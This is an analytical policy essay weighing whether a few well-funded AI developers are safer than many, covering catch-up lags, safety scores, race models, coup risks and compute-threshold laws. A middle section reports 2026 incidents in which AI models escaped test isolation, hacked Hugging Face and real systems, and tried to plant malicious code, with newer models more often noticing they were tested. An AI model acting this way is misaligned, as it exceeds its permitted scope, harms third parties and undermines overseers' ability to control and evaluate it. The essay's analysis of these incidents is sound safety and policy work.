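In an example from Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This fall in cost illustrates the access effect, which by itself makes the barrier look temporary. But the performance effect keeps the leaders ahead, and they extend their lead by spending more and keeping some of their methods private.

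Leaders lose this advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute helps little and everyone else can catch up. But in a contest such as financial trading, even a slight advantage can bring most of the reward.

The access effect is easy to put into numbers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a follower with 1/k of the original compute can reproduce it after

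T = ln(k) ÷ ln(g) years

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls fivefold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match that capability after about 1.4 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 5). If it falls threefold a year, the lag is 2.1 years. Epoch AI estimates that it falls about sixfold a year, which would make the lag 1.3 years.

Meanwhile, leading developers are spending more on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's stays the same, the tenfold gap between them will grow to 73-fold by the time the follower has reproduced the old model, or to 183-fold if that takes 2.1 years.

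Both periods are much longer than the measured lags, because followers do more than wait for better methods. If a follower's own compute grows by a factor of s each year, and distillation cuts what it needs by a factor of d, the time becomes

T = ln(k ÷ d) ÷ ln(g × s)

The table uses a tenfold gap at the start, fourfold growth in the follower's compute and a threefold saving from distillation.

| What the follower does | Needs fall threefold a year | Needs fall fivefold a year |
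|---|---|---|
| Keeps its compute constant | 25 months | 17 months |
| Increases its compute fourfold a year | 11 months | 9 months |
| Does that and also distils | 6 months | 5 months |

The result for a follower that both adds compute and distils is close to the measured lags, though different assumptions could produce the same figure. Choosing between threefold and fivefold changes the result by eight months for a follower with constant compute, but by only about one month for one that adds compute and distils. How long a capability stays exclusive therefore depends heavily on who the followers are. For example, a university department with a fixed budget may wait two years for something that Moonshot can build in six months.

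Some followers have caught up much faster than the average rate of progress would predict. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier by Anthropic, with about an eighth of the estimated training compute. If the compute needed for a given score falls fivefold each year, an eightfold saving should have taken 1.3 years. Whether better methods or distillation explains the difference, followers can catch up in less than 1.4 years.

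### Danger at a fixed level and danger from being ahead

Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on what makes a model dangerous. Some dangers begin at a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear. The access effect brings that level within reach of more and more people, so limiting the number of frontier developers only delays the danger.

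Defenders can use the delay. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time", in which people with access to the best closed models can get ready before others have the same capability without safeguards. If preparing takes D months and the lag is L months, the public is exposed for

D − L months

or not at all if L is larger. Suppose software companies need three months to find and fix the flaws that a new model could exploit. A lag of six months is then enough. If it takes three years to build up vaccines and protective equipment against a new biological threat, the same lag leaves the public exposed for 30 months, and the difference between a lag of four months and one of eight hardly matters.

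This arithmetic assumes that someone notices the danger on the first day and that defenders get access to the model. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers may discover a dangerous capability only after releasing the model widely. They also doubt that a lead always helps defenders. Even a very good protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

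Other dangers come from being ahead. An attacker's model may be dangerous only while it is better than the models that protect its targets, and a company or government may be able to dominate others only while the others have no comparable model. An old model loses this kind of danger as other models improve, but the performance effect renews the leaders' advantage with each generation. Having few developers could then keep the dangerous capability in few hands for years, as long as the same organisations stay in front.

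In that case, having few developers would prevent more harm, but their power would also do more harm, because outsiders would have to trust the same organisations that hold the lasting advantage. Five developers could therefore still be better or worse than fifty.

If a sufficiently capable system could escape its developer regardless of what other systems exist, then loss of control becomes a danger at a fixed level of capability, which the leading developers would reach first. A lag before others catch up would not protect outsiders from an accident at the leading developer, so that developer's care matters more than how many others follow it.

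A developer that wants few competitors should therefore say which danger it has in mind. If it names weapons or hacking, it also needs a plan for when an open-weight model catches up. Without one, its proposal would still protect the developer's market after it had stopped protecting the public.

### Downloading a model is not building one

The open-weight lag shows how soon people can use a capability without the original developer's permission. It is weak evidence of how soon a small team could build one, because the leading open-weight models come from well-funded companies. These include Amazon, one of the world's largest buyers of computing equipment, and Z.ai, whose shares, according to KrASIA, rose more than 2,000% between its stock-market listing in January 2026 and late June. Z.ai also has long experience. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) traces Z.ai's series of models back to March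 2021 and suggests that the company has worked on one line of models for longer than almost anyone in the industry.

A lag of three months is compatible with the claim that only organisations with very large compute can build frontier models. At most, it shows that this group is somewhat larger than the five leading developers. People who cite Kimi or GLM as proof that anyone can now build such models are confusing the ability to download a model with the ability to train one.

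The followers may also depend on the leaders' models. Lambert thinks much of their catching up probably comes from constantly distilling the best closed models, though he expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls that model "somewhat distilled" and puts it at least four months behind the closed frontier, and more likely six. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on harder security tasks. If these writers are right, the lag would grow once the leaders stopped selling access to their best models.

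The lag would also grow if fewer companies released their models' weights. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot could have kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed altogether. If every Chinese developer had kept its models closed, the lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93, based on the best American open-weight model.

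Once a company has published a model's weights, the model is cheap to run, and people without suitable hardware can pay a hosting company to run it. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. *The Price of Progress* (2025), co-written by Neil Thompson of MIT, found that the price of running a model that achieves a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year.

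Researchers have shown that recent open-weight models can do work that would help an attacker, and the models' safeguards did little to stop AISI's testers. A developer that keeps its model closed can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall published weights, and anyone who runs them can remove the safeguards.

A rule that let only a few well-resourced companies train frontier models would not prevent this kind of misuse, because those companies could still publish the models' weights. The rule would also have to cover release.

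## Are a few well-funded developers safer than many?

Money helps with safety partly because much of the work costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. A developer has to test each new model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights from theft and study whether it behaves as intended. Suppose doing this properly costs $300 million a year. That would be less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but more than the $216 million of research compute in Z.ai's filings. A small company that managed to train an equally capable model would be under much more pressure to skip some of the work.

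The richest developers also tend to keep their best models closed, which makes access easier to restrict. Anthropic offers its Mythos 5 model by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of another Anthropic model, Fable 5, within days of its public release. But a small developer can keep its models closed too.

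The argument from fixed costs is stronger for testing and security than for research. Each developer has to test its own models and guard its own weights. But once someone publishes a way to make models more honest, everyone can use it, so the high cost of research is a reason to share results but has little bearing on how many developers there should be.

### Do richer developers score better?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most useful comparison. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies. A score of 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. The compute figures are Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 and cover five of the nine companies.

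| Developer | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 996,000 | 1.32 | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | no estimate | 0.88 | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | no estimate | 0.87 | F | C− |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 0.65 | D− | F |
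| DeepSeek | no estimate | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | no estimate | 0.33 | F | F |

Among the five companies with compute figures, those with more compute tend to score higher. The rank correlation is 0.7, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. With only five companies, chance alone would produce a match at least this close about 12% of the time.

The link is clearest in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers before release. All five companies in Epoch AI's table scored above an F, and the four outside it got an F, which is what we would expect if the fixed-cost argument is right. The link is much weaker for current harms, the category closest to outcomes, which includes safety benchmarks and the handling of serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher in that category than Meta and xAI. So richer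 developers do more of the work that is supposed to make models safe, but it is less clear that their models behave more safely.

The scores also partly measure openness. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey all ranked above the four that did not. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies disclose and cannot check their claims. One indicator also rewards companies for endorsing the institute's own 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

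Among the well-funded developers, resources explain little of the difference in scores. Anthropic had about twice as much compute as xAI but scored four times as high. Growing budgets did not bring better grades either. Since the previous winter's edition, four companies' grades had fallen and only Meta's had risen, although OpenAI, one of the four, was roughly tripling its spending on compute. The institute had added two indicators and a new grader, so small changes may mean little. The graders gave no company better than a C+ overall. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits.

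### The incidents of 2026

The index used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Over the following two months, several of the best-resourced developers had serious failures.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped the systems meant to isolate them while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and data. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said that its customers' data was not affected.

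OpenAI had missed several warnings. One of its teams noticed some of the behaviour in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July a security team rebuilt the affected system without understanding what the models had been doing, and testing resumed. More money might not have prevented this, because the monitoring tool worked and people misjudged what it had detected. OpenAI also discovered that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

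OpenAI's resources did help it respond. It isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed large training runs, hired outside security experts and published a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, investigated the models' behaviour separately.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic found four such incidents. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

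Mythos 5 then caused trouble in tests by the UK's AISI. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but the project's developer rejected it. iTnews reported that AISI had found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking, so the conditions were unlike ordinary use.

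Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that AISI could not at first tell when the model had understood that its actions were real. In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* made an innocent misunderstanding less plausible. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test, it attacked no less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also mentioned more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

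These incidents show that a large budget does not guarantee safety, but they don't show that rich developers are less careful than poor ones, because the richest companies have the most capable models, run more tests and look harder for failures. Anthropic, for example, had Claude review 9.2 million test transcripts for similar cases. A company that never searches its records will appear to have had no incidents. A fair comparison would count serious incidents per test among models of similar ability, with smaller developers searching as thoroughly as larger ones.

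### What outsiders could establish about Anthropic

A developer with a large safety staff also has an interest in how it describes its failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a critic's complaint that Anthropic blamed its incidents on a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" in a letter to Congress, and later walked this back. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

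Anthropic has also published unflattering information about itself. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

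Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment risk in their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

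This finding complicates the safety claim. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, a poorer developer with a weaker model gets the same protection without spending anything on it, and Anthropic will lose that protection as its models improve.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it did not redact any of it. Two weeks later, METR, which had much more access, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research was low. However, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying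 it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable safety concern, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

### Safety work that needs less compute

Moonshot, which has far less money than the leading American companies, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a precaution that costs little. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Still, filtering suits an open-weight model better than adding a refusal, because a user can train away a refusal but would have to teach the model the missing material.

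Safety researchers can also learn a lot from small models. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) uses them to show that malicious training data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) reports methods that reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The best of these methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

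The second result supports both sides. The models under study were small, but AI agents working at Anthropic devised the methods, so access to strong models helped. Success on a small model also doesn't guarantee success on a large one, which is why Anthropic wanted to study frontier models. A department with modest compute can evidently do useful safety research, but somebody has to check the results on frontier models.

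### Would fewer developers race less?

The claim that fewer developers are safer appeared in academic work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team receives a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

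A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore add precautions without losing as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which gives

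s = Δ ÷ e

or s = 1 if Δ is larger than e. A leader with a big lead can afford to be careful, and one with a close and hated rival cannot. Averaging over the random capabilities gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | High enmity (e = μ) | Low enmity (e = μ ÷ 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 14% |
| 30 | 97% | 69% |

The percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. In the model, extra teams increase the danger only by making it more likely that the two leaders are nearly level. If two developers are already level, removing the other 28 does not change the danger. On the index that ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro second at its release, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within five points of one another. In a race that close, reducing the field to those three companies would do little to let them slow down.

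The model also shows that reducing enmity between teams can lower the risk of disaster more than reducing the number of teams. The risk is lower with 30 teams and low enmity than with three teams and high enmity.

The model's result depends mostly on four assumptions: the first team to succeed takes everything, each precaution slows a team down, no regulator imposes a minimum level of safety, and the teams cannot make binding agreements. If coming second is still profitable, or precautions also make a product better, teams have less reason to cut corners. If a regulator can enforce a high minimum level of safety, the number of teams no longer matters much. The model also does not address the safety claim, because it assumes that all teams have the same motives and that a given level of safety slows each of them equally.

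Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety is μ ÷ (n × e) or 1, whichever is smaller. Three teams with low enmity would then take every precaution, and the risk of disaster would fall from 14% to zero. On this reasoning, OpenAI increased the danger when it published its record of pretraining loss. But the model leaves out agreements, which real developers need information about each other to negotiate and verify.

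### When one careless decision is enough

Racing is not the only reason to worry about numbers. Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, take only one developer to make and nobody can reverse them. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg examined such cases in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, but each developer able to build one has to judge this for itself. If each independently makes the mistake of releasing with probability p, then the chance that at least one does is

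1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one does so is 14% with 3 developers and 79% with 30. This can happen even if no developer is reckless, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic developer, and a larger group is likely to include a more optimistic one.

The formula assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. Suppose each developer still has a 5% chance of releasing, but four of those five percentage points come from an error they would all share, such as trusting the same faulty test. The chance of a release is then 7% with 3 developers and 30% with 30. More developers still add risk, but much less than if their mistakes were independent.

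The formula also gives every developer the same p. If three developers each err with probability 10%, the chance that at least one errs is 27%, about the same as for 30 developers that each err with probability 1% (26%). So which developers remain matters as much as how many, and the fewness claim depends partly on the safety claim. A policy that kept the three richest companies would help only if they were reasonably careful.

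The same arithmetic applies to acts that do good. If a danger has gone unnoticed and each developer independently has a 5% chance of finding and publishing it, the chance that at least one will is 14% with 3 developers and 79% with 30.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by acting only if most of its members would. They did not conclude that the world needs fewer actors. Under a majority rule, the chance of a mistaken release in the original example falls to 0.7% with 3 developers and to practically zero with 30, so having more developers would make the decision safer. Getting all of them to obey the vote would be hard, especially across borders, and critics such as Gomez would probably see a vote among competitors as another cartel.

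Having fewer developers also makes inspection easier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. It would have struggled to do the same for 50 companies. But inspectors also need to know what to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for telling whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify. Until they do, a regulator watching five companies may know little more about this risk than one watching fifty.

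### The dangers of having too few

Having few developers lowers some risks of accident by putting more power in fewer hands. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research non-profit, explain how a small group might use that power to take over a state. People who seize or abuse power have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and some of them refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do those jobs instead. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could become dangerous:

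- The head of a company or government could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person and not to the law.
- Someone inside a developer could give its models a secret loyalty that survives when the army or civil service adopts them.
- A few people could get exclusive access to the best systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The third danger conflicts with the race model because it grows with the leader's advantage. The large lead that allows a developer to be careful in that model also leaves everyone else unable to resist. A larger gap between first and second place could therefore reduce the risk of an accident and increase the risk of a coup. Whether that is an improvement depends on how likely each one is, and there is no track record from which to estimate either.

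Limiting the number of developers is also a crude way to prevent coups. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments train models to refuse to help with seizures of power, audit them for secret loyalties and give several independent institutions access to strong capabilities. A company could do most of this whether it had few competitors or many. These measures would be harder to enforce with only one developer, because nobody outside it would have comparable systems to check its models with.

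In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought considered the extreme case of merging all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single project would end racing between Western companies, but it might alarm China into going faster. A government could protect one project more closely than several, but that project would also be a more valuable target for spies. The researchers thought the overall effect was very unclear, but tentatively guessed that merging the projects would be bad because it would concentrate power. That objection is weaker for five companies, since they can at least check each other.

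With fewer developers, a single failure can also do more damage. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance a year of a severe security breach, and the world's users are split equally among developers. With 5 developers, the chance of at least one breach is 5%, and a breach affects a fifth of all users. With 50, the chance is 39%, but a breach affects only a fiftieth. The expected share of users affected is 1% either way. Concentration is more dangerous if harm grows faster than the number of people affected, as it would if hospitals, banks and ministries all failed together. But if one stolen model is enough for a catastrophe, however few customers it had, then having many developers is worse.

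Outsiders can also catch what a developer misses. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own models four days later. Willison considers the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is "hurting our ability to secure our software". If only a few companies have the best systems, fewer defenders can use them to protect everyone else.

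Lawmakers responded to the incident by trying to make large developers easier to control. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, described in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, would require these developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. But under the bill they would have to report only a short list of events that happen outside structured testing. OpenAI's models broke out during a test, so the company might not have had to report the incident that the bill's sponsors cited.

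### Getting the safety without the concentration

Governments could supply compute to people who have no product to sell. The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, has 5,448 chips comparable to the H100, about 0.3% of OpenAI's capacity. At 25% utilisation, and if nobody else used it, it could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 86 days. That is two and a half times the training compute Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1. A public machine of this size is therefore too small to compete at the frontier, but it is ample for studying open-weight models that are only months behind. Using it this way also avoids adding another competitor to the race, as building a public frontier model would.

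Shared tools could lower the fixed cost of testing. AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so small developers don't have to write their own. Sharing works less well for security, because each company has its own staff, offices and networks to protect. Sharing also spreads mistakes. All four of the incidents Anthropic found took place in tests built by the same outside partner. If every developer relied on one supplier of tests, one error could mislead them all, so having several suppliers would be safer.

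Under a liability rule, each developer pays for the harm it causes, so careful companies of any size pay less and a government need not decide how many developers there should be. But nobody can pay more than they own, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a company that could pay the full damages would take it. A company worth $500 million can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only $500,000 and it has no financial reason to take it. Liability alone therefore gives richer developers a stronger incentive to take precautions, which is a reasonable argument for the claim that a few well-funded developers are safer than many.

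Compulsory insurance would reduce this advantage. An insurer that had to cover the whole $10 billion would charge a careless developer more, and a small company could show that it was careful by getting a low premium. But insurers set prices from past losses, of which AI has few, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that ruined a country. To address this, Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that when a developer causes a modest harm that could easily have been an uninsurable one, courts add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. A court could try this in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, which did limited damage but showed that models could escape their developer's controls.

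## Whom do compute thresholds and licensing rules burden?

A company that wanted regulation mainly to keep out smaller competitors would favor rules they would struggle to meet. So far, laws on frontier AI have mostly spared small developers and put the heaviest duties on the largest. These laws use a compute threshold, which is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Three American states also use a revenue test. Bills now before Congress would go further, and one would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Smaller developers could find that requirement much harder to bear.

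### The rules and where they stand

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Report to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and others the Commission designates | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
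| California SB 1047 (2024) | Models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Adopt safety protocols before training | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety frameworks and reports, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Similar, plus registration, fees and a 72-hour deadline for incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
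| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly as in California | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | Advanced models | Obtain approval before release | Pending |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Advanced models | Meet government safety standards, admit government testers | Discussion draft |

President Biden's 2023 order was the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues). The order is no longer in force, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the European one.

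The European rule is more flexible. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and that the European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA, a training company.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it targeted only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and imposes most of its duties only on companies with large revenues.

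SB 53 requires developers to disclose information but doesn't set a minimum level of safety for their models. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes two tiers. Every developer of a model above the threshold must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a short report on each release, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

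New York largely copied this. Its additions include a charge on large developers alone for a share of the regulator's running costs, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The federal bills would give government much more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, including the FRONTIER Act. All three would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

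### What it costs to reach a threshold, and who has

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP then costs

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $14 million

and a run of 10^26 costs about $140 million. Both would cost over half as much again at the 25% utilisation assumed earlier. A well-funded start-up could therefore pay for a run at the European threshold, but few companies could afford one at the American threshold.

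Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so any count of the companies above each threshold is an estimate. The American threshold, together with the revenue test, almost certainly covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Even SpaceXAI, which has the least compute of the five, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days if it used all its chips. Amazon and Alibaba easily pass the revenue test, so whether they are covered depends on how much compute their largest runs used. This suggests that the rules cover between five and seven companies. The explainer *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, written about an earlier draft of SB 53, counted only three models above that draft's thresholds.

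The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers more developers. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above it, from about a dozen developers. Some of the smaller Chinese companies are probably near it. Going by the filings discussed earlier, MiniMax spent about $32 million on final training runs and Z.ai about $26 million. A single run using all of either company's spending would have passed the European threshold and reached about a fifth of the American one.

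Estimates of compliance costs are rough. In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, used language models to estimate the work needed to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act. His estimate was roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, that is $220,000 to $560,000, or at most about 0.1% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million.

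This covers the paperwork but not testing and security, which cost far more. The state laws mostly require companies to describe their testing and security. Audits will add to the cost. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.4% of revenue from a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and about 0.004% from Anthropic. The burden falls more heavily on smaller covered companies, but it seems very unlikely that losing 0.4% of revenue would drive one of them out of the market.

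### Why the simple capture story fits badly

Most of the mismatches between SB 53 and the risks it addresses favour the large developers' smaller competitors. The Assembly committee named DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, but Epoch AI estimates that R1 used only 4% of the compute above which the law treats a model as frontier. OpenAI's o1 may have used 40%. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors could train the most powerful model in the world and still escape most of the law's duties if it had no revenue.

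The exemptions for smaller companies also grew as the bills moved forward. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns. New York replaced its own test for large developers with California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company trying to burden its challengers would have wanted a lower threshold.

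But the same negotiations also made the laws lighter for the largest companies. California dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

This looks more like weakening regulation, which Moss and Carpenter think is now the more common form of capture, than like building a barrier to entry. A large developer might also welcome a light law because it satisfies the public and makes a stricter one less likely. Olney made much the same argument to the railways in 1892. Such support would be self-serving without excluding anyone. It would also be risky, since Illinois has restored the audits that California gave up, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws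 Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis of a national standard.

### How a fixed threshold changes its effect

A threshold that binds only the leaders today will bind more companies later, because chips get cheaper and developers spend more. A company that can now afford a fifth of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run will reach that threshold in about 14 months if its compute grows fourfold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

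As compute gets cheaper, a threshold based on cost lets developers use more of it before they are regulated. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training both used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million in compute. If the price of compute falls by 30% a year, a 10^26 FLOP run that costs $140 million today will cost about $48 million in three years, and a developer could then use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching the $100 million threshold. The revenue test in SB 53 spares small companies the heavier duties however much compute they use. The European threshold has neither protection, so the worry about small developers is more justified in Europe.

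Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger it is meant to address. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can help a novice make a weapon, and the compute needed to train such a model falls fivefold a year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 4 × 10^24 in two years, which is below every threshold in the table. To keep covering such models, legislators would have to lower the threshold and regulate many more developers.

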